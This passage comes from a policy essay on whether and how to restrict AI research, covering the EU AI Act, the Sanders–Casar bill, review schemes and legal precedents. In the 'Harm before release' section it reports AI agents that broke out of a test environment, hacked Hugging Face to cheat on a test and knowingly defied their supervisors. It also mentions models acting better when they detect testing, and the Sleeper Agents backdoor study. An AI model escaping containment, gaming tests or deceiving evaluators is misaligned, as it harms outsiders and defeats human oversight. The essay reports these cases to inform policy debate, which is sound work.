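Castro called many of the worst risks "speculative", and much of the case for free research depends on his being right. Ng tried to put a number on the risk that AI wipes out humanity within a century by multiplying the chances of three steps:

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 1 in 1,000);
- other leading systems fail to spot it or stop it (less than 1 in 100);
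- the system gains the means to do it (less than 1 in 100).

The result is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Ng called this a hypothetical example with debatable assumptions, and making each figure ten times larger raises the result to one in 10,000. The steps also depend on one another, since a system clever enough to deceive the other systems is more likely to be able to do the rest. Many of the researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the danger far higher. Ng thinks people, including AI scientists, tend to overestimate unlikely disasters they can easily imagine.

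In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", like electricity or the internet, and see no need for drastic policies. They take misuse seriously, but in their 2026 essay they ask for stronger justification when a policy acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders–Casar bill does the first two, but as an act of Congress it would not bypass normal lawmaking.

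Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to attack. Governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they do not depend on keeping a model secret. Restrictions could collapse after a single breakthrough in cheaper training, such as the university group's tenfold saving. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare for such a discovery rather than forbid the research, as MIRI would.

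Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little of this defensive work so far. Better defences are also aimed at human attackers with limited skills and resources. They would do less against the kind of system that MIRI fears, which Kapoor and Narayanan doubt anyone will build.

### How the European Union exempts research

The EU's AI Act shows how a law can put this position into practice. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) analyses the Act's two main exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing and development, including commercial work, until the system or model goes on the market or into service.

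The exemptions are narrower than they sound. "Making available on the market" means supplying something in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model to a public website could therefore count, even though major AI conferences encourage researchers to do this. A university might reply that its upload was not commercial, so the legal position is uncertain. On their reading, the university group could expect roughly the following.

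| What the group does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model on its own computers | Exempt |
| Works with a company that hopes to sell the result | The scientific exemption may fail, because research is no longer the sole purpose; the wider exemption lasts until sale or use |
| Posts the weights online for anyone to download | May count as placing the model on the market |
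| Tries out a medical adviser on real patients | Not exempt; it needs a testing plan or a supervised trial scheme |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of subliminal manipulation, emotion recognition and biometric identification. But the bans generally apply to selling, supplying or using such a system. A laboratory can build a social-scoring system to study how it discriminates, though it risks a fine of up to €35 million if it goes outside the exemptions. The EU has banned certain products without banning the research behind them, whereas ControlAI's draft would make it a crime merely to pursue a listed scientific objective.

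The EU has since amended the Act. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They delay many of the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months and lengthen the list of banned practices from eight to ten, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The two new bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Like the older bans, they forbid people to market a system or put it into service, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The research exemption was still in the Act in September, when lawmakers were asking whether it was too broad.

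### Harm before release

They were asking because of the incident at OpenAI that Sanders and Casar cited in support of their bill. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

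According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. A law that covered only released models would never have applied to it. By Ng's definition, the model was still technology and therefore not something to regulate.

The incident also bears on the one exception to free research that Ng allowed in 2023. He approved of the limits that biologists placed on some genetic experiments in 1975, because a virus could escape from the laboratory and nobody could switch it off. He saw no realistic risk that AI would escape, but he was thinking of a system that could outwit all of humanity. The attack on Hugging Face was nothing like that. Still, an experiment did get out of a laboratory and harm an outsider, which is close to the danger that persuaded him to accept limits in biology.

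David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, describes other ways a model could do harm before release. Thieves might steal it, or staff might release it by accident. Researchers may build a dangerous model on purpose, to study how to make others safe. Tests may not reveal the danger, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

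LeCun thought governments should respond to such cases by waiting for real harm in a small trial and then correcting the fault, as they did with early cars and aircraft. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack could count as a useful warning, but the corrections have not come quickly. Anthropic had a similar incident soon afterwards, and by early September another had emerged in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

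European officials were not certain whether the AI Act covered what had happened. The Act's exemption for testing does not cover real-world trials, but its drafters did not plan for a laboratory test that reaches the real world on its own. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. "That is not enough for legal certainty," replied Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act.

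The duty to report incidents is just as uncertain. The attack involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the EU's reporting rules probably cover the attack because Sol was involved, and that they would not have covered it if the unreleased model had acted alone.

### Counting internal use as deployment

Supporters of free research can answer much of this objection by treating a model as deployed once anyone, including its developer, puts it to practical use. Some laws already reflect this idea. Under the AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. California requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

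California requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if the loss of control causes death or injury and the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It is not publicly known whether the model behind the Hugging Face attack took that much. LawAI wants the state to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed, and to apply this rule to all of a leading developer's models.

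Making this reply means giving up much of the original position. Etzioni wanted existing agencies to regulate cars and medical devices, but none of them is responsible for a model that writes code inside the company that made it. Someone would need the power to inspect AI companies before they have a product to sell.

Regulation of deployment also has to cover tests. OpenAI was evaluating its agents when they got out, and a company in that position could reasonably say that it had not deployed them. To prevent a repeat, a law would have to tell researchers how to contain certain experiments and what to monitor. Chemists work under similar rules and remain free to choose what they study, but an experiment that may proceed only under monitoring is already controlled research. The law would also have to make developers guard a model's weights as soon as training produced them, because someone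 can steal a model that nobody is using.

None of this would ban a research topic. The university group could still look for its tenfold saving, publish the method and be responsible only for the models it trained. Supporters of free research want to regulate use for this reason. Janků wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all, because a rule on internal use would restrain a dangerous model only once it existed.

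## The case for review, conditions and managed access

A government can leave every topic open and still require the riskiest projects to pass a test before work starts, before publication, or before outsiders get the results. People who favour this approach agree with MIRI that some harms come too early for product law to prevent. But they doubt anyone can write a sound list of forbidden topics in advance, because the risk depends largely on how a team does the work and who receives the results. A reviewer can judge each project separately and approve it with conditions.

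The university group with the tenfold saving would probably do better under this system than under MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop it at the outset. A reviewer could let the group try its idea at 10²¹ FLOP if it kept the code on a secure server and asked again before the run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The reviewers would then hear of any success before the rest of the world did, and if the idea failed, as many do, nobody would be in danger. This assumes that reviewers can recognise a dangerous project and have the power to stop it.

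### Review before the money arrives

Universities already have committees that review research on people, but these are poorly suited to judging AI research. Under US federal rules, they must protect a study's participants and should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. A project that trains a model on public text has no participants, so a committee may never review it.

Stanford University tried to fill this gap by attaching an Ethics and Society Review to one of its AI grant programmes. Applicants describe the harms their project might cause to society and how they would reduce them. A panel reads the statement and can ask for changes, and the researchers get no money until the process is complete. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme,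 reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that 58% of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced their project's design, and that all were willing to go through it again.

Those are the researchers' own impressions, from one rich university, and a changed design is not necessarily safer. But the panel had leverage because it acted before the plans were fixed and the money was released. It would have no such leverage over a company that pays for its own research.

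### What conferences ask of authors

AI researchers build their careers largely on conference papers, which gives conferences some power over them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest, told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. Authors of theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences. A weak statement could not by itself get a paper rejected, but reviewers could refer worrying papers to ethics specialists. A year later, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, on which authors report whether they have discussed possible harms to society. It kept the ethics review for papers that reviewers flag.

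In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six voluntary recommendations on responsible publication. It wanted researchers to disclose the likely consequences of their work, laboratory heads to consider the risks early in a project, and conferences to review high-risk papers separately. By 2023 the Partnership was writing guidance on how companies should release large models, which had become a more pressing question than what researchers put in their papers.

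The university group fills in a conference form only after it has trained its model, and by then it may have posted the paper online. The chairs could reject the paper, which would hurt the authors' careers, but anyone who had learned the method would still know it.

### Paperwork without power

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that review of this kind can do harm by making people feel they have dealt with a problem, which they call ethics laundering. They write about military use of AI, but the argument applies more widely. Researchers, universities, funders and buyers can each blame someone else, while an institution that holds back loses grants to one that does not.

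A small mathematical model in their appendix shows how these weaknesses combine. In a chain of *n* organisations, each carries 1/*n* of the responsibility, and all of them coordinate with probability α^(*n*−1). The enforceable share of responsibility is therefore α^(*n*−1)/*n*. With their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, this is 0.774/6, or about 13%.

The model then lets each institution choose a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1. Restraint earns prestige, γ*r*, but carries a penalty of κ*r*². An institution also gains β(1 − *r*)*r̄* by holding back less, where *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors, so the incentive to defect grows as others become more careful. If every institution does what is best for itself, they all settle at *r* = γ/(2κ + β), which is 0.15 with the default values of γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. Multiplying the two results gives about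 0.02, so even flawless ethics paperwork would prevent only about 2% of the harm.

These numbers are invented, and the model is biased towards the remedy Sahoo and colleagues prefer, a formal veto, because it assumes that a veto brings enforcement to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto requires. No real committee would be that effective. But the multiplication is a fair way to describe what happened at NeurIPS, which required a written statement but provided little power to act on it.

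Their proposed veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. Universities could write it into contracts, and funders could make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards. A committee could use the veto only for reasons agreed in advance, such as a credible military use, and researchers could appeal. Civil rights advocates and people from heavily surveilled communities would have as much say as the technical experts. The veto might stop a university from giving face-recognition software to an army, but it would not address the case of the university group, whose method becomes dangerous once it is published.

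### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages during 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so in February it released only a version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave outsiders time to work on ways of detecting machine-written text.

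By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had built their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and posted it online. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, and OpenAI could conclude that its caution had done little harm. Nobody can tell what would have happened if the company had released everything in February.

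Staged release gives a developer time only until someone else catches up. It also assumes that a smaller version of a model reveals what a larger one can do. If a dangerous ability appears only at full size, the early stages will look reassuring, and the developer cannot take back the full model once it is released.

### Managed access

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, only through an online service with a waiting list. It did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. An owner's control under managed access depends on what it hands over, as the university group later found.

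| What vetted users receive | What the group can do if one of them breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Use of the model through an online service | See the requests, refuse them and close the account |
| A copy of the weights, under contract | Sue, if it finds out |
| The training method | Very little, since the user has already learned it |

Managed access suits models better than ideas. A hospital could use the group's model through the online service without learning how to train another. But other scientists could not check the claim of a tenfold saving without seeing the method, and anyone who had seen the method could use it elsewhere. The group might let two or three trusted laboratories repeat the experiment and publish only whether the claim held up.

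Managed access requires somebody to decide whom to trust, and a well-known employer is the easiest evidence to check. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI shared larger versions early with four research partners, all American institutions. One, a centre that studies extremism, examined how terrorists might use the model, which is the kind of work managed access should encourage. A capable researcher in Nairobi with no famous employer would have found it harder to get access. Large institutions also have lawyers to negotiate the contract and staff to run a secure computer system.

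A public body could reduce this bias by vetting individuals once, publishing its criteria and hearing appeals. Some bias would remain, because the body will always know less about a stranger than about a professor at a famous university. Checking someone's employer also does little to stop a trusted employee with bad intentions. And if a company does the vetting, it can turn away its critics. The researchers who doubted Google's story about the operating system, for example, would have had to ask Google for the logs.

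### Permission that depends on proof of safety

The most demanding form of review would make developers prove that a system is safe before they build it. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recommended this in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus often criticises AI companies, wants a federal AI agency and would accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. But he opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI", which he considers too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the sponsors underestimate how hard it is to measure whether a system matches human abilities.

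Marcus suggests that they borrow some wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's rule, companies could keep developing narrow tools, along with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to demonstrate "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee it.

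This shifts the burden of proof to the project. Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but here the project must wait until the authority is convinced. Marcus likes this because it gives a company that wants to build a stronger system a reason to pay for safety research. A permanent ban, which only Congress could lift, would give the company much less reason to do so.

The idea is closer to the other proposals than it seems from the argument over the bill. MIRI's restrictions and the pause that Sanders and Casar propose would also end once certain safety conditions were met. Marcus disagrees with the bill's sponsors about superintelligence, which they would ban however strong the evidence that it was safe.

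Nobody yet knows what "high assurance" would look like. Before training, a developer can offer plans, security audits and results from smaller models, but, as Barnett warns, nobody can reliably predict what the new model will be able to do. After training, the authority can test the model itself, but by then a dangerous system may already exist. A sensible authority would probably allow only a small increase in capability at a time and study each model before approving the next. This would work if abilities grow gradually, but much less well if they jump.

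The effect of Aguirre's rule would depend on its standard of proof. If no developer can meet the standard, the rule is a moratorium. If the authority accepts a large volume of favourable test results as proof, companies will learn to produce that volume. The rule also needs to tie "current frontier" to a date, because otherwise every approved system would raise the level below which nobody needs permission.

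Aguirre's wording also covers systems but not methods. A model that matches gpt-oss-120B would be far below today's frontier, so the university group could train it and publish its discovery without permission. Readers would need permission to use the method to build a stronger system, but building one secretly would be easier because it would take only a tenth of the computation. Researchers would have more freedom than under MIRI's agreement, but methods that MIRI wants to keep from spreading could be published.

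### Limits companies set for themselves

No government yet applies Aguirre's test, but in November 2026 Anthropic applied something like it to itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the industry to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

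Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest because it had decided that its security and its alignment methods were not yet good enough for the next generation. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and alignment means getting a model to behave as intended. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse, and is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

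Another of Anthropic's new rules requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve its successors. Constantin adds that Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The rule addresses a concern of supporters of free research, that a company can use a model before releasing it. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but probably not for finding a fault that appears only after months of use.

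Amodei writes that rival American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay for these steps could use up a large part of a company's lead. For the same reason, a company acting alone cannot wait very long. He hopes that rivals will copy good practices once job candidates start choosing employers because of them, and says he has seen this happen many times, though he gives no figures. He is also asking for a law that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

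Anthropic wrote the standard that delayed its model and will decide whether it has met that standard. When waiting becomes expensive, a company's directors have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that the work is done, but an independent authority could still refuse permission.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) says Amodei's essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development while the two countries negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race ahead, they would want the United States to resume development as slowly as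 it could without losing to China.

### Safety secrets and trade secrets

Companies that limit what they publish usually do so for both competition and safety. OpenAI cited both when it released GPT-4 in 2023 and withheld the model's size, training data and methods. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted, because the same method would help both a reckless developer and a reputable competitor.

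The evidence outside reviewers need can be hard to separate from information that could help other developers, as a case from late 2026 shows. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, including that progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

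Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from the company alone. METR examined a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Any rule that takes effect at a threshold will face such disagreements, and METR could only publish its opinion.

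Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

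Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne was in effect asking for managed access. Anthropic's argument that disclosure would help other developers is a strong reason not to publish the report, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that does not build AI, unless the company fears a leak. If the committee gets the report, it will still need technical advice, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

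## Whether forbidden research can be defined, and whether the law may forbid it

A ban has to define the research it covers more clearly than a review does. A reviewer who finds a standard vague can question the researchers and attach conditions to their project, but a criminal court has to decide whether the work was already illegal when they did it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a conviction could mean up to 20 years in prison. In many countries, judges could also overturn a ban for restricting speech or science.

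### The precursor clause

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill and introducing it. Their summary in early September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system must beat people in most domains or tasks. A model that only equalled a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant would fit the earlier wording but not the later one. This partly answers the objection from Marcus, who had called the ban too broad three weeks earlier. But a court would still need an agreed list of domains to count, and there isn't one.

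Another clause covers systems far below that level. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and use inside a company would count as deployment, as Reason explained in November. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

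The phrase "could lead to" does not specify how likely the result must be or how many further steps may come before it. A better memory or a cheaper way of storing data could lead to superintelligence. If a court treated the six traits as examples, developers would have to guess what else was illegal. If it treated them as a complete list, the phrase would matter less, but the traits are themselves broad. Even a small model can deceive a player, for example, by playing the murderer in a detective game. Stan reports that the bill's temporary pause applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, applies to systems of any size.

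Reason's main criticism is that the bill would already cover the leading AI models. When the sponsors introduced it, they complained that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the sponsors' own list. Reason points out that a system that automates research is covered regardless of how much it speeds up the work. That would hold even if lawyers disputed whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

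The sponsors could accept this and say that today's leading models are too dangerous to keep. That position would be coherent, but much more drastic than a pause on building new models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the clause makes even possession an offence. Read literally, it would cover a student who had downloaded an open model that was good at finding security flaws.

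Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. There is a good argument for penalizing recklessness, because the accident that MIRI fears would come from developers who meant no harm. If the law required intent, a company could train ever larger models and plead that it had not wanted them to learn to hack. But as Barnett argues, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Every developer of a large model knows that it might acquire a forbidden trait, so a prosecutor could call almost any such project reckless.

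American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down part of the Armed Career Criminal Act, which named burglary, arson and extortion and then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The justices objected that nobody could tell how to estimate the risk or how much risk was enough. The words "could lead to" raise the same two questions. The government would reply that the Armed Career Criminal Act made judges assess an imaginary typical crime, whereas under a research ban they could examine a real AI system.

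Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would have to solve the same problem. When an interviewer asked him how it would work, he pointed to this bill, but according to Reason, the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Under ControlAI's draft for the UK, a court would check whether a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. That is easier, because a judge can find out who signed a plan without deciding what an AI system might lead to.

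### Five projects under three rules

The table applies three rules to five research projects. The rules are Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement, the precursor clause, and a research exemption like the EU's, which lasts until someone sells the result or puts it to use. An interpretability tool is software that helps researchers see how a model arrives at its outputs.

| Project | Article VIII | Precursor clause | EU-style exemption |
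|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper training method | Controlled or prohibited | The method is probably legal, but a model trained with it is illegal if it has a listed trait | Free until the model goes on the market or into use |
| An interpretability tool | Probably allowed, unless it also improves training | The tool is legal, but the models most worth studying may be illegal | Free until the tool goes on the market or into use |
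| A test for dangerous capabilities | Probably allowed on existing models | A positive result suggests that the tester possesses an illegal system | Free in the laboratory, but not in real-world trials |
| A medical image model | Allowed and encouraged | Legal | Free until doctors try it on patients |
| A more efficient chip | Controlled or prohibited | Probably legal | Not covered, because the AI Act regulates AI systems and models |

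The rules give the same result only for the medical image model, and MIRI would still intervene there if the method improved AI of every kind. They give different results for the chip because MIRI wants to control everything that makes powerful AI easier to build, whereas the precursor clause applies to what a finished system can do, such as deceive people, which a chip cannot do.

Under the American bill's precursor clause, the university group with the tenfold saving could probably publish its method, but it might commit a crime by keeping the model that proved the method worked, since a model as good as gpt-oss-120B can certainly mislead people. By contrast, under Article VIII of MIRI's agreement, the group could not lawfully look for the method, but it could go on using gpt-oss-120B.

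Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted at research that "advances towards ASI" or would undermine the agreement. That wording is not obviously more precise than "could lead to". However, their agreement sets up an office to classify activities, so a researcher could ask in advance whether a project is allowed. The office can change its answer later, and Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may eventually have to expand.

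### Why safety research is the hard case

Researchers who study dangerous AI need examples of it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training. This was useful to anyone who had assumed that such training would remove a hidden fault. But the researchers had to build a deceptive system on purpose, so under the precursor clause they could not argue that the trait was unexpected.

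Testing for dangerous capabilities raises a similar problem. The tester tries as hard as possible to make a model hack into a computer or plan a weapon, because a weak attempt would prove little. If the model succeeds, the tester has evidence that somebody, possibly the tester, has broken the law. A company could reasonably decide that it was safer not to test. The summary from Sanders and Casar does not mention an exemption for safety or university research. Without one, the clause could discourage the research that would show which systems it covers.

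Article VIII would be more lenient toward both projects, since neither is meant to make AI more capable. But their results may do so anyway. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published interpretability research on "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, a team based largely at Stanford used a task modelled on induction heads to design H3, an alternative to the transformer that can generate text faster. An official reading a proposal for the Anthropic research would have had no reason to stop it.

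An exemption based on purpose would help honest researchers, but every leading AI company employs safety researchers and could claim the exemption by putting its strongest model in their care. An exemption for named laboratories would be easier to enforce, though it would favour large institutions, much as managed access does. The law could instead exempt certain acts, such as testing an existing model in a secure building, while still forbidding the training of a more capable one. This would protect most testing and interpretability research, but not the work of safety researchers who think they need a stronger model than anyone yet has, which MIRI would not want protected.

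### Lists of chemicals and lists of ideas

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, is often suggested as a model. It sorts chemicals into three schedules.

| Schedule | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas |
| 2 | Chemicals that could serve a weapons programme and have modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and dyes as well as mustard gas |
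| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses on a large scale | Phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics |

Even Schedule 1 allows some research. A country may keep up to a tonne of these chemicals in total for research, medicine and protective work such as testing gas masks. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. An equivalent rule for AI might let a few secure laboratories keep dangerous models for study. But model weights can be copied, unlike sarin, so a thief would need to steal them only once.

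The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly guide inspections. The ban itself depends on purpose and covers every toxic chemical not intended for a permitted use. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because waterworks and factories need so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. The ban also covers new poisons that have not been listed. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury, but making them for use as weapons was already illegal.

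A definition this broad can be used against people it was not meant for. American prosecutors used the law that implements the convention against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn to her thumb. In 2014, after Bond had spent years in court, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to treat ordinary local crimes as chemical warfare. Researchers charged under a phrase like "could lead to" might also win in the end, but many others would avoid the subject for fear of being charged.

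Chemicals are easier to list than ideas because a molecule has a structure. A laboratory can test whether a sample is sarin, and inspectors can weigh it. Training methods are harder to classify because two can look quite different on paper and do the same thing, or share most of their code and do different things. Inspectors also have no way to test what a researcher is thinking. The closest equivalent to weight in AI is the amount of computation in a training run, which is why MIRI's limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are far more precise than its categories of research. But unlike a gram of sarin, which will be just as deadly in ten years, 10²⁴ FLOP will probably produce a much more capable model by then.

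A precise list of forbidden ideas would also be dangerous to publish. Officials can ban sarin by name without revealing how to make it, but if they describe an algorithm exactly enough for researchers to avoid it, they may give away most of what is needed to use it. If they banned training models by a particular new method, every reader would learn that the method worked. They could keep the list vague or secret, but then researchers would not know what was forbidden.

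### Secret from birth

American atomic law makes a whole subject secret and lets officials release the harmless parts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of atomic weapons and the production of material for them. Congress kept the category when it rewrote the law in 1954. Lawyers call information in this category "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a government document.

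This suited a field in which nearly everyone worked for the government. In AI, most leading researchers work for companies, and many others routinely publish their work. If Congress made methods for training general-purpose AI born secret, the university group would hold a state secret as soon as its experiment succeeded, and it might commit a crime by describing the result to a visiting colleague. Officials would have to clear thousands of harmless papers a year before anyone could discuss them.

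The rule has had one serious test in court. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents and interviews. The government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to block publication. American courts are very reluctant to block a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw a difference between a history and the workings of a bomb, and he noted that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed courts to issue such orders. He wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

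Warren's order lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, gave much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine printed Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

In *The Progressive*, a judge stopped the publication of dangerous science even though its author had used only public sources. Supporters of a ban on AI research can cite the case, but it is a weak precedent because it is a preliminary order from one trial judge. The university group would also have a better defence than the magazine had. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart looked for damage that was direct, immediate and irreparable. A paper on cheaper training could cause a catastrophe only if somebody built a dangerous model with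 the method and then lost control of it or misused it. If MIRI is right, the damage would be irreparable, but the government would struggle to prove that it was direct or immediate.

### Code as speech

In the early 1990s, the United States classed encryption software as a weapon, alongside tanks and missiles, and anyone who exported it without a licence risked prosecution. Companies could easily get permission only for weak versions, usually with a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Software sold inside the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values. The 40-bit limit became more restrictive every year because faster computers made the keys easier to break. Better algorithms have the opposite effect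 on a ceiling on FLOP, because they let researchers do more with the same amount of computation.

Officials had trouble deciding what counted as software. When the engineer Phil Karn asked in 1994 about a well-known textbook on cryptography, the State Department told him that he could export the book freely. It then refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the code printed at the back. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a judge in Washington ruled against him.

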